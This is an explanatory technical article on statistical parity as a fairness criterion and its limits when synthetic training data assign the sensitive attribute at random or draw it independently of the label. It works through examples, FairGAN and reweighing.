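# Statistical parity and its limits when the sensitive attribute is generated independently of the label

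## What statistical parity requires

Statistical parity is a fairness criterion for decisions about people. It requires every group defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, to receive the favourable outcome at the same rate. If a bank approves 40% of the men who apply for a loan, it must also approve 40% of the women who apply. The survey *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists other names for the criterion, including demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking.

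Machine learning researchers apply statistical parity both to a trained model's decisions and to the records it learns from. The second use matters most for synthetic data, which are artificial records that a developer samples from a model of real ones. Because the developer controls the sampling, they can make the records satisfy parity by construction, most simply by generating the sensitive attribute independently of the outcome. But equal rates in these records do not guarantee equal rates among the people the trained model will later make decisions about, because those people do not come from that sampling process.

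### Origins

American scholars argued over numerical tests of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, around the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and then largely let the subject drop. It returned in machine learning around 2009. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), a workshop paper, considered data whose labels depend on an attribute such as sex, and observed that a classifier trained directly on such data reproduces the dependence. It set the task of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of the attribute. Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer later addressed the same task for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. Their motive was partly legal, since a biased process may have produced the labels and the law forbids decisions that repeat the bias. Their paper won a prize for lasting influence a decade later, according to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for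 CYS paper* (2020).

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave the standard formal treatment of the criterion under the name "statistical parity" and argued that it is insufficient by itself.

### The definition

Four quantities describe each person. The sensitive attribute S is the characteristic that defines the groups to compare. The label Y is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, with Y=1 for the favourable outcome. The features X are the other recorded facts, which the model uses to make its prediction. The prediction Ŷ is also the decision here, so Ŷ=1 if the model selects the person.

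P is the distribution of the real people about whom someone will make decisions, and Q is the distribution from which the training records come. A developer using ordinary data hopes that Q resembles P, but a developer using synthetic data chooses Q and may deliberately make it different from P. P(…) denotes a probability among the real people, and Q(…) denotes the same probability among the training records.

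A model satisfies statistical parity on P when Ŷ is independent of S there. For two groups, A and B, this comes down to one equation:

P(Ŷ=1 | S=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=B)

Each side is a selection rate, the share of a group that the model selects. Dwork and colleagues used a more general set-up, in which a procedure gives each individual a probability for each possible outcome. They compared two groups by the total variation distance between their outcome distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. A procedure satisfies parity "up to bias ε" if that distance is at most ε. With only two outcomes, the distance is the gap between the two selection rates.

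Independence is symmetric, so under exact parity, knowing a person's outcome doesn't help an observer predict their group. Approximate parity limits this inference less than the proposition in *Fairness Through Awareness* suggests, because the proposition uses the same ε for predicting outcome from group and group from outcome. For example, if a model selects 2% of one group and 1% of another group of the same size, the selection rates differ by only one percentage point, but two-thirds of the selected people belong to the first group.

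Small rates like these are a good reason to look at the ratio as well as the difference, which is the parity gap and which many papers call the risk difference. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, used the ratio because the American rule of thumb for hiring is stated as a ratio. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, preferred the difference because its size is easy to interpret and it appears in the numerator of a standard significance test for two proportions, though they granted that one could argue as well for a ratio.

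### An example population

In a hypothetical population with two equal-sized groups, A and B, the only feature is a test on which people score either high or low. In group A, 60% of people score high, compared with 30% in group B. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers have Y=1.

The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose label is favourable, P(Y=1 | S=s). It is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for A and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for B, so the labels themselves have a gap of 0.18. A model that selects exactly the high scorers selects 60% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 0.30.

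| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a high test score | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Base rate | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Selection rate, selecting all high scorers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| False positive rate | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The model has made the gap wider than it was in the labels, and a little algebra explains why. Any process that depends only on the test gives the favourable outcome to high scorers with some probability h and to low scorers with some probability l. Group A's rate is then 0.6h + 0.4l and group B's is 0.3h + 0.7l, so the gap is

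0.30 × (h − l).

For the labels, h is 0.8 and l is 0.2, which gives a gap of 0.18. For the model, h is 1 and l is 0, which gives a gap of 0.30. The model's gap is larger because its yes-or-no decisions replace a probability of 0.8 with 1 and a probability of 0.2 with 0.

Selecting the high scorers is the most accurate rule available, so the gap does not come from a fault in the training. The rule is correct for 80% of people in either group, and knowing a person's group would not improve it. The formula also shows that a rule using only the test can achieve parity only when h equals l, which means the test has no bearing on the decision.

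### Parity of what, and in which population

The figures 0.18 and 0.30 measure different things, which we can distinguish with two terms. Label parity means that Y is independent of S in a given dataset or population. Prediction parity means that Ŷ is independent of S in a given population.

Kamiran and Calders defined the gap in a dataset's labels separately from the gap in a classifier's decisions. In their example of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women have the favourable label, so the labels have a gap of 40 percentage points. A classifier's gap is a separate number, found by running the classifier on a dataset and counting its decisions. *FairGAN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) applies this distinction to synthetic data. It requires a generator to satisfy both "data fairness", which is equal label rates in the generated records, and "classification fairness",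 which is equal selection rates when a classifier trained on those records is applied to real ones.

Parity depends on the population as much as on the quantity measured. Suppose a developer generates a population Q in which 45% of each group score high, without changing how scores relate to labels. Both groups now have a base rate of 0.47, so label parity holds on Q. The rule that selects high scorers takes 45% of each group, so prediction parity holds on Q as well. Applied to the real population, the same rule still selects 60% of A and 30% of B. Both measurements are correct, so a claim that a model "satisfies parity" is incomplete unless it names the population measured. Feldman and colleagues noted this limit in their own definition, which applies to the given dataset and not to any broader one.

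A third form of parity applies to the score used to make the decision. Many models first compute a score R between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that Y=1, and select a person if R exceeds a threshold. Selection rates that are equal at one threshold may differ at another. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, therefore proposed strong demographic parity (strong parity), which requires R to be independent of S, so that selection rates are equal at every threshold.

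In the example, an accurate model gives high scorers R = 0.8 and low scorers R = 0.2. It selects everybody at a threshold of 0.1 and nobody at 0.9, so parity holds at both. At 0.5, the gap in selection rates between groups is 0.30, which an auditor who checked only the two extreme thresholds would miss.

To measure how far a model is from strong parity, Jiang and colleagues averaged the absolute gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For groups A and B, the gap is 0.30 for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.18. They proved that this average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' scores, which is the smallest average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. A common shortcut, requiring only equal average scores, is much weaker. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group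 score 0.9 and half score 0.1, the averages are equal, but a threshold of 0.6 selects none of the first group and half of the second.

Both definitions are still used. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) starts from strong parity and then relaxes it, on the grounds that exact fairness is nearly always unattainable when usefulness also matters.

### Error rates and the selection-rate identity

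Unlike its main rival criteria, parity does not depend on whether decisions are correct. Those criteria use the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of people with Y=1 who are selected, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of people with Y=0 who are selected. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equal opportunity as equal TPRs across groups. Equalized odds requires both equal TPRs and equal FPRs, which means that Ŷ is independent of S among people with the same label. A model can satisfy equalized odds and still select one group more often, as long as the difference arises because the groups have different shares of people with Y=1.

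A short identity ties these rates to parity. Within group s, everyone whom the model selects has either Y=1 or Y=0. Write b for the group's base rate and add up the two kinds:

selection rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

Collecting the terms in b gives

selection rate = FPR + b × (TPR − FPR).

The identity holds for any model and any population, including each group taken separately with its own three numbers. The unrounded figures give 0.273 + 0.56 × (0.857 − 0.273) = 0.60 for group A and 0.097 + 0.38 × (0.632 − 0.097) = 0.30 for group B.

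In an invented hiring example from the survey by Makhlouf and colleagues, a model selects four of seven men and two of five women. The false positive rate is one half for both sexes, so the gap comes from the second term. Among men, the base rate is 5/7 and the true positive rate is 0.6, which raises the selection rate to 0.57. Among women, the base rate is 3/5, but the true positive rate is only 1/3, below the false positive rate. The model is therefore more likely to select an unqualified woman than a qualified one, and the second term lowers the selection rate to 0.40.

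Under equalized odds the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and the identity reduces to

prediction gap = label gap × (TPR − FPR).

TPR − FPR always lies between −1 and 1, so such a model cannot have a larger gap than the labels. A perfect predictor has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so it reproduces the label gap exactly. Unequal error rates therefore explain why the gap widens from 0.18 to 0.30 in the example. Among people with Y=1, 86% scored high in A but only 63% did in B, because a larger share of B's successes come from its many low scorers. The rule treats two people with the same test result identically, yet it violates statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

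### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and proxies

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is direct or intended discrimination, and in machine learning the term usually refers to a decision rule that uses S. Disparate impact arises when an apparently neutral rule produces widely different outcomes for different groups. The doctrine goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power Co., in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that hired on the basis of intelligence tests and high school diplomas. Race was not a stated criterion, but both qualifications correlated strongly with it. Feldman and colleagues pointed out that disparate impact is not automatically illegal, since an employer can defend the rule as a business necessity.

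The rule in the example never uses S but selects members of B at half the rate of members of A, so it has a disparate impact without disparate treatment.

A proxy, a feature that carries information about the sensitive attribute, makes this possible. The test is a proxy because two thirds of high scorers belong to A, compared with little more than a third of low scorers. Deleting S from the data is therefore a poor safeguard. Hardt and colleagues called this approach "fairness through unawareness" and judged it ineffective, because other features can stand in for the missing one. Kamiran and Calders named the remaining discrimination the redlining effect.

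Proxies and parity gaps are closely related. Feldman and colleagues used the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups, to measure how well a person's group can be guessed. Random guessing gives 0.5. Any decision rule can be used to guess the group, by guessing "A" for everyone it selects and "B" for everyone else. If the rule's selection rate is higher for A than for B by a gap g, this guess has a balanced error rate of (1 − g)/2, or 0.35 in the example. So a large gap on P is possible only if the inputs to the decision reveal the group. If the model does not use S, the features must reveal it.

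### The appeal of parity

An accurate rule can violate statistical parity, so requiring parity needs a justification. The best one is that the labels may be unreliable. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are both defined with Y as the truth about a person, but Y often records somebody's earlier decision. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The available measure of crime is arrests, and police send more officers to areas where minorities live, which raises arrest counts there for reasons other than crime. Error rates computed from these labels are therefore distorted. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it compares selection rates, which are calculated without Y.

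Parity is also easy to check. An auditor needs only each person's group and the decision they received. The auditor doesn't need to see the features or the model's workings, or wait to find out who repaid a loan, which may take years. The definition is simple enough for a law or a company policy to adopt directly.

Statistical parity is easy to impose on data. In the table of ten job applicants, changing one man's label to unfavourable and one woman's to favourable closes the 40-point gap. A developer generating synthetic records can draw favourable labels at the same rate for both groups. The reason to do so, according to Kamiran and Calders, is that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data is likely to make less discriminatory predictions. They tested this on unmodified data. In *FairGAN*, Xu and colleagues later described a stronger claim, that the predictions will also be free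 of discrimination, as the fundamental assumption behind methods that alter the training data. For synthetic data, this means assuming that parity in the labels under Q will produce parity in the decisions under P.

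## Assigning the sensitive attribute at random

The simplest way to give synthetic data label parity is to generate realistic features and labels and then put each record in a group at random. The developer fits a generator to the real pairs of X and Y, leaving S out, and samples as many artificial records as they need. For each record they toss a coin to choose the group, weighting the coin so that every group has its real share of the population. If the generator is perfect, the training distribution is

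Q(x, y, s) = P(x, y) × P(s).

Features and labels occur together exactly as often as they do among real people, and S is independent of both.

Randomly shuffling the column that holds S in an existing table has the same effect. Each group keeps its exact size, but the values of S are no longer tied to the people in their rows. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) includes shuffling as one of four strategies for training neural networks, because it breaks the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label.

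With either method, label parity holds except for chance variation. If a developer draws 10,000 records from the example population, half in each group, the difference between the two base rates has a standard deviation of about 0.01. A gap of one percentage point is therefore unsurprising, and the typical gap shrinks as the dataset grows.

Researchers also use random assignment to build test cases with a known answer. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) presents a method for finding groups in which a feature is unusually important to a model. To check for false alarms, the researchers created 4,000 artificial people, drew their sex and race at US census rates, and generated an outcome from three unrelated variables. The method correctly found no such groups. *De-biased Representation Learning for Fairness with Unreliable Labels* (2022) likewise assigns the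 sensitive attribute at random in a synthetic benchmark of 10,800 records. Random assignment suits these tests because they need a population without group differences. It becomes a problem when a developer uses the data to represent a population that has such differences.

### Every rule passes on the synthetic data

A developer may want to check a model by running it on synthetic records held back from training and comparing the groups' selection rates. On data with a random S, every rule that decides from X alone passes this check. Let r(x) be the probability that the rule selects a person with features x, which is 0 or 1 for an ordinary yes-or-no rule. The selection rate of group s on the synthetic data is

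Q(Ŷ=1 | S=s) = Σ r(x) Q(X=x | S=s) = Σ r(x) Q(X=x),

where the sum runs over all possible values of x. The first equality holds because the rule uses only the features, and the second because the coin ignores them. The last expression does not contain s, so the rate is the same for every group.

The proof holds for any r, even one designed to discriminate. In a census dataset that lists each person's role in the household, the rule "select every husband" would satisfy parity on the synthetic records, although it selects hardly any women in the real population.

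Switching to another fairness criterion does not help. Among synthetic records with the same label, S is still independent of X, so the rule also satisfies equalized odds. The same argument holds at any threshold, so a model that produces a score satisfies strong parity. More elaborate audits also fail. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a second model used to predict a person's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If the first model uses only X, its explanations contain no information about a randomly assigned S, so the inspector can do no better than chance.

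In the example population, random assignment produces the distribution Q from the previous section, in which 45% of each group score high. The 45% is the average of the real figures, 60% and 30%, because each synthetic group is a random sample of everybody. The rule that selects all high scorers gives these results:

| | Synthetic A | Synthetic B | Real A | Real B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
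| Selection rate | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

No analysis of the synthetic records could recover the right-hand columns. Suppose that 90% of A and none of B had scored high in the real population, or that 45% of each group had. The rule's real gap would be 0.90 in the first case and zero in the second, instead of 0.30. But as long as scores relate to labels in the same way, random assignment turns all three populations into the same synthetic data.

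This loss of information also makes the model harder to correct. Many fairness methods adjust training by comparing the groups, which requires knowing who belongs to which. *FairSplit* (2026) tests one such method on photographs of celebrities. Ordinary training left a parity gap of 52.8 percentage points, and the method cut it to 21.8 even when 10% of the sensitive labels were missing. When the sensitive labels were shuffled, the method did no better than ordinary training. A developer who publishes data with a random S therefore removes the information that later users would need to apply such a method.

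### The trained model stays the same

An algorithm that learns to predict Y from X learns the same rule from these records as from the real data with S deleted, apart from differences caused by sampling noise and errors in the generator. It receives only pairs of X and Y, and their distribution is the same in both cases.

Nor does it matter much if the developer supplies S as an input. For a person with features x in group s, the best estimate that the synthetic data support is

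Q(Y=1 | x, s) = Q(Y=1 | x) = P(Y=1 | x).

When the sensitive attribute S is assigned at random, it makes no difference to the estimate of the label, so an accurate model learns to ignore it. Random assignment therefore removes the usual source of disparate treatment, which is the gain in accuracy from using S directly. For the same reason, a random S is useful for testing whether a model uses the attribute directly.

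Disparate impact remains. On the real population, the gap between groups A and B is

Σ r(x) [P(X=x | S=A) − P(X=x | S=B)].

Random assignment leaves the rule r unchanged and cannot change how features differ between real groups. The gap is exactly what it would be if S were deleted (0.30 in the example).

In *Beyond Privacy*, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023) give a similar example. The sensitive attribute influences a feature B, and B and another feature C influence the label. A publisher copies the real data but chooses the sensitive attribute at random. A user trains a model on the copy, finds that its predictions are uncorrelated with the attribute, and confidently deploys it. On real people, the model discriminates heavily through B. In *DECAF*, van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021) had already pointed out that any dataset can look fair when measured on its own data if its publisher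 randomises or removes the sensitive attribute. They proposed judging a synthetic distribution by evaluating its best predictor on a named population, normally the real one.

Removing S can also make a model use a feature that has no bearing on the outcome. Suppose that in another population 60% of A and 40% of B have Y=1 regardless of test score, while 60% of A and 30% of B still score high. A model with access to S does not use the test scores. If it selects everyone with a better than even chance of Y=1, it selects all of A and none of B.

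Without S, the test becomes useful as a proxy for the group. Two thirds of high scorers belong to A, so 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 53% of them have Y=1. Most low scorers belong to B, and only 47% of them have Y=1. The model therefore selects the high scorers, who make up 60% of A and 30% of B, even though the test doesn't help predict Y within either group. Removing S narrows the gap in selection rates from 1 to 0.30 but doesn't close it.

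### Deleting the attribute in practice

The benefit of deletion depends on how strongly the label depends on S given the features. Much of the evidence comes from Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people that *TabFairGAN* (2021) traces to the 1994 US census. The label is favourable if a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and researchers commonly use sex as the sensitive attribute.

On the Adult dataset, sex adds little information beyond the other features. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that removing sex from the inputs barely changed the accuracy or disparate impact of several algorithms. In *Learning to Ignore* (2021), the parity gap was 0.16 with sex as an input and 0.17 without it.

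More recent work finds the same pattern on Adult and a larger effect on the COMPAS reoffending data. In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) removed only the direct link from S to Y. Most of their generators did this by using a randomly drawn value of S to generate each person's label, while the features still depended on the person's own S. They then trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real people. On Adult, the average gap stayed at 0.159 with diffusion models and at 0.200 with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. It fell by about 0.02 in the other two families of generators, which was within the margin of error. On COMPAS, the gap fell in all four families, by between 0.04 and 0.11. The direct link seems to have mattered more there, but even the largest drop, from 0.338 to 0.226, left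 most of the gap.

Van Breugel and colleagues got less consistent results when they deleted sex from Adult before fitting their generators. With a Wasserstein GAN, a type of neural generator, the gap on real people fell from 0.189 to 0.078. With a simpler GAN, it rose from 0.089 to 0.120. These changes probably reflect the quality of the generators as well as the deletion. With the Wasserstein GAN, the AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random person with Y=1 above a random person with Y=0) fell from 0.798 to 0.739. The simpler GAN gave classifiers an AUROC of only 0.567 even before the deletion, close to the 0.5 of random guessing.

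A developer could also delete the proxies, but would have to find them first. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which reveals it only through a combination of entries. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes institutions that keep green, yellow and red lists of variables for this purpose, and quotes a complaint that regulators have given them no concrete guidance. A list of single variables can flag the name but may miss the browsing history.

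### The FairGAN experiment

Xu and colleagues (2018) compared random assignment with *FairGAN*, a generator they designed to improve on it. All their generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network, the generator, turns random noise into artificial records, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell these from real records. The generator learns to produce records that the discriminator misclassifies. Because many of Adult's features are categorical, Xu and colleagues added a pretrained decoder that converts the generator's output into discrete values.

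"FairGAN: Fairness-aware Generative Adversarial Networks" compares its model with two naive versions. NaïveFairGAN-I is an ordinary GAN for X and Y with a randomly assigned S. NaïveFairGAN-II generates records for each group and uses two discriminators. One is trained to distinguish real pairs of X and Y from generated ones, without access to S, and the other is trained to predict S from a generated pair. In theory, both synthetic groups follow the average of the two real groups' distributions after training. If the real groups are equal in size, random assignment gives the same distribution.

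FairGAN has the same two kinds of discriminator, but its realism discriminator, D₁, also receives S. It can therefore reject a record that would be plausible for a man but not for a woman. The generator G draws s at its real frequency and produces x and y to go with it. Training solves

min over G, max over D₁ and D₂, of V₁ + λV₂,

with

V₁ = E_P[log D₁(x, y, s)] + E_Q[log(1 − D₁(x, y, s))]

V₂ = E_Q[log D₂(x, y) | S=1] + E_Q[log(1 − D₂(x, y)) | S=0].

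Here E_P is an average over real records and E_Q is an average over generated ones. D₁ outputs the probability that a record is real, and the group discriminator, D₂, outputs the probability that a generated record belongs to group 1. λ sets the weight of the group discriminator.

Xu and colleagues showed what the generator minimises when both discriminators are as good as possible. Leaving out constants, it is

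JSD(P(x, y, s), Q(x, y, s)) + λ JSD(Q(x, y | S=1), Q(x, y | S=0)).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. The left-hand term is zero only if the synthetic data reproduce the real population, including its group differences. The right-hand term is zero only if the synthetic groups do not differ. As Xu and colleagues acknowledged, the generator cannot make both terms zero, so its output is a compromise that depends on λ.

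For the main experiment they set λ to 1 and generated five datasets with each method, each as large as Adult. They trained three types of classifier on half of the records and tested them on synthetic and real data. None of the classifiers used sex as an input. These are the results for the linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two labels with a flat boundary:

| Training data | Label gap | Prediction gap, synthetic test | Prediction gap, real test | Accuracy, real test |
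|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Adult | 0.1989 | – | 0.1784 | 0.8469 |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.1798 | 0.1341 | 0.1712 | 0.8363 |
| NaïveFairGAN-I | 0.0025 | 0.0018 | 0.1580 | 0.8340 |
| NaïveFairGAN-II | 0.0062 | 0.0073 | 0.1579 | 0.8356 |
| FairGAN | 0.0411 | 0.0371 | 0.0461 | 0.8217 |

Random assignment reduced the label gap from 0.1989 to 0.0025, which is within the range that chance would produce in a dataset of this size. The classifier's gap on synthetic test records was similarly small, at 0.0018. But on real people it was 0.1580, compared with 0.1784 for a classifier trained on the real data. The other classifiers had similar gaps on real people after random assignment, with 0.1602 for an SVM with a curved boundary and 0.1506 for a decision tree.

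No classifier used sex, so the gap of 0.1784 is already the result for real data with S deleted. A perfect generator with a random S should produce the same gap. The gap measured with a random S is 0.02 lower. Imperfect generation probably explains part of the difference, because the ordinary GAN's gap was also slightly lower, at 0.1712.

A parity test on the synthetic data can miss a large gap in the real data. Xu and colleagues trained an SVM on the real data to predict sex from the other features, and its balanced error rate was 0.1538. A rule that selected everyone the SVM classified as a man would have a parity gap of 1 − 2 × 0.1538 = 0.69 on the real data. The same rule would satisfy parity on the records from NaïveFairGAN-I.

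Classifiers trained on FairGAN's data had a much smaller parity gap on real people. The gap averaged 0.0461, about a quarter of the gap after training on real data, even though FairGAN's synthetic labels were further from parity than those of either naive version. Sex was also harder to predict from FairGAN's features, with a balanced error rate of 0.3862, though this was still below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. When Xu and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 2, the gap on real people shrank and accuracy declined slightly.

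The gap varied widely across the five generated datasets, averaging 0.0461 with a standard deviation of 0.0424. A developer who generates only one dataset could therefore get a much larger or smaller gap. For the decision tree, the average was 0.0754 and the standard deviation was 0.0641.

Training on FairGAN's data instead of real data also lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues considered this loss small, but accuracy on the Adult dataset has little room to fall. A model that rejects everybody has perfect parity and an accuracy of about 0.76, according to the baseline Golob and colleagues give. The classifier trained on real data improves on this by nearly 9 points, and the one trained on FairGAN's data by about 6.

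### Why FairGAN's smaller gap is not guaranteed

Xu and colleagues attributed FairGAN's success to the independence of its generated features from S. They reasoned that if these features do not reveal a person's sex, a classifier trained on them will treat the sexes equally on real data. But in real decisions the classifier receives real features, which still depend on S. *Synthetic Data* (2022) notes more generally that a predictor's fairness is relative to a distribution of features, so a predictor that is fair on synthetic data can be unfair on real data.

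The naive generators in the same study are a counterexample. Their features are practically independent of the S in the records they generate, which is the condition that FairGAN's group discriminator promotes, but classifiers trained on those records still had a gap of 0.158 on real people. Giving the group discriminator more weight cannot make this condition guarantee parity, because random assignment already makes the discriminator's term of the objective zero.

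FairGAN's advantage must therefore come from how it changes the features and labels. A small demonstration by Xu and colleagues suggests how this works, using a single feature that clusters around 1 in one group and around 3 in the other. Random assignment gave each synthetic group both clusters. FairGAN, whose realism discriminator has access to S, instead moved the groups closer together, so that each formed roughly a single bell curve with a similar mean.

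Moving records in this way can weaken the relationship between a proxy and the label, so a classifier trained on the moved records may rely less on the proxy. In the example population, the gap on real people would close only if the synthetic records made the test score irrelevant to the decision. FairGAN's objective does not measure whether this happens, because one term compares synthetic records with real ones, the other compares synthetic groups with each other, and neither applies the trained classifier to real people.

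Later results with FairGAN have been mixed. When van Breugel and colleagues ran it on Adult and trained a small neural network on the output, the gap on real people was 0.097 ± 0.018, roughly half the 0.180 they found with the original data. They also tried it on Credit Approval, a set of 379 applications in which they had artificially denied credit to members of one ethnic group. There the gap was 0.510, about the same as the 0.520 from a Wasserstein GAN with no fairness constraint.

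The Credit Approval result is weak evidence against FairGAN. The dataset is tiny, the researchers were testing a competitor to their own method, and their classifier could use ethnicity directly, which Xu and colleagues had ruled out. The result is also hard to reconcile with the main text of *DECAF*, which describes FairGAN's debiasing on this dataset as similar to the new method's. DECAF's gap in the same comparison was 0.011.

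FairGAN's developers later built FairGAN+, which trains the classifier together with the generator. In *FairFinGAN*, Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues (2026) repeat the expectation behind the original design, writing that classifiers trained on fairness-aware data "are expected to produce fair outcomes", although they evaluate the classifiers separately from the data.

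## Drawing group and label independently, then generating the features

Random assignment produces label parity by cutting every link between the sensitive attribute and the rest of the record. A developer who wants each synthetic group to keep its own features can instead cut only the link between S and Y. They draw a group s at its real frequency, draw a label y at its real frequency without regard to s, and then generate features typical of real people with that group and that label. If the generator is perfect, the training distribution is

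Q(x, y, s) = P(s) × P(y) × P(x | s, y).

Records with the same S and Y form a cell, so two groups and two labels make four cells. This construction changes only the cells' sizes. Within each cell, the features have the same distribution as among real people with that group and label.

### Reweighing gives the same distribution

Kamiran and Calders reached this distribution without generating any records. In a method they called reweighing, every real record receives a weight that depends on its cell:

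w(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y).

The numerator is the share of the population the cell would have if group and label were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. Since P(x, y, s) = P(s, y) × P(x | s, y), multiplying by the weight cancels P(s, y) and leaves the Q above. A learning algorithm that counts each record in proportion to its weight therefore has the same task as one trained on perfect synthetic data.

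In the example population, 47% of people have Y=1 and each group makes up half. If group and label were independent, each group's Y=1 cell would contain 0.5 × 0.47 = 23.5% of the population.

| | A, Y=1 | B, Y=1 | A, Y=0 | B, Y=0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share of the population | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Share under independence | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Weight | 0.84 | 1.24 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
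| Share of the cell with a high test score | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The weights make successful members of B and unsuccessful members of A count for more. In Kamiran and Calders's table of ten job applicants, the only man with the unfavourable label gets a weight of 2. Some learning algorithms cannot use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also proposed resampling. In their example with 40 records, resampling duplicates records in the two cells that have 8 and drops records from the two that have 12, so that all four have 10.

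Making all the cells equal, as in that illustration, is a special case of the construction. It makes each group half of the data and sets both base rates to one half, whatever these proportions are in the real population. Label parity only requires the groups to have the same base rate, which can take any value, and the groups may differ in size.

The documentation of AIF360, a software toolkit for fairness methods, describes reweighing as weighting examples "to ensure fairness before classification". This claim covers only the training data, where the weights equalise the labels across groups. The weights do not constrain the classifier trained on that data.

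### Selection rates inside the synthetic data

When S is assigned at random, any rule that uses only X has equal selection rates across groups on the synthetic data. When S and Y are drawn independently, the same rule can fail parity on the synthetic data because features still depend on group among people with the same label, as the bottom row of the table shows.

Suppose a developer generates four equal cells from the example population and trains a model on the test score alone. In the synthetic data, 80% of high scorers and 24% of low scorers have Y=1, so the model selects the high scorers, as before. It selects (0.86 + 0.27)/2 = 0.56 of A and (0.63 + 0.10)/2 = 0.36 of B, a gap of 0.20 even though the labels have none. On the real population, the same model selects 0.60 of A and 0.30 of B. If the synthetic data keeps the real overall base rate of 0.47 instead of one half, the synthetic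 selection rates change only slightly, to 0.55 and 0.35.

The selection-rate identity gives the further condition that parity needs. Both synthetic groups have the same base rate b, so subtracting one group's identity from the other's leaves

prediction gap on Q = b × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − b) × (FPR_A − FPR_B).

With b = 0.5, the gap in the example is 0.5 × 0.226 + 0.5 × 0.176 = 0.20. The gap is zero if the model has equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, which is equalized odds. It can also be zero if the two differences have opposite signs and cancel, but they would not cancel if the developer had chosen a different base rate b.

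A developer can be sure of equalized odds in advance only in special cases, such as when the model predicts every label correctly. Equalized odds also holds when the features are independent of S among people with the same label, because any rule based on X then has the same error rates in both groups. Drawing S and Y independently does not ensure either condition. A model that satisfies parity on Q may still violate it on real people, whose base rates differ.

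Unlike random assignment, this construction lets a developer detect differences in error rates between the groups by testing a rule on held-back synthetic records. True and false positive rates in each group depend only on how features are distributed within each combination of group and label. An accurate generator preserves those distributions, so the rule has the same rates on the synthetic data as on the real population.

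Kamiran and Calders's tests on unaltered Adult records fit this account. Reweighing and uniform resampling, which preserve the features within each cell, narrowed the gap less for a given loss of accuracy than preferential sampling did. Preferential sampling also brings the cells to the sizes that independence requires, but it duplicates and drops the records closest to the decision boundary, which changes the mix of features within each cell. It reduced the gap from 17.93 percentage points to 0.11 with a nearest-neighbour classifier, but only from 16.48 to 3.32 with a decision tree, although the cell sizes were the same. All of these methods equalised the label rates, so equal label rates cannot explain why the results differed so much.

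### Models that can use the group

An accurate model learns to ignore a randomly assigned S. Under independent sampling of S and Y, it can have a reason to use S that did not exist in the real population. For a person with features x in group s, the synthetic odds of a favourable label are

Q(Y=1 | x, s) / Q(Y=0 | x, s) = [P(Y=1 | x, s) / P(Y=0 | x, s)] × w(s, 1) / w(s, 0).

Reweighing multiplies each group's odds of success by a constant, which is below 1 for the group with the higher base rate and above 1 for the other. In the example, the constants are 0.84/1.20 = 0.70 for A and 1.24/0.85 = 1.45 for B. A high scorer's actual chance of success is 80% in either group, but a model trained on the reweighed data with S as an input predicts 74% for a high scorer in A and 85% for one in B.

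At a threshold of 0.5, this changes no decisions. At a threshold of 0.75, the original model selects all high scorers, which is 60% of A and 30% of B. The new model selects none of A and the same 30% of B, so the gap reverses from 0.30 in A's favour to 0.30 in B's. Data built for parity has led the model to treat people with identical test results differently because of their group, which American law calls disparate treatment.

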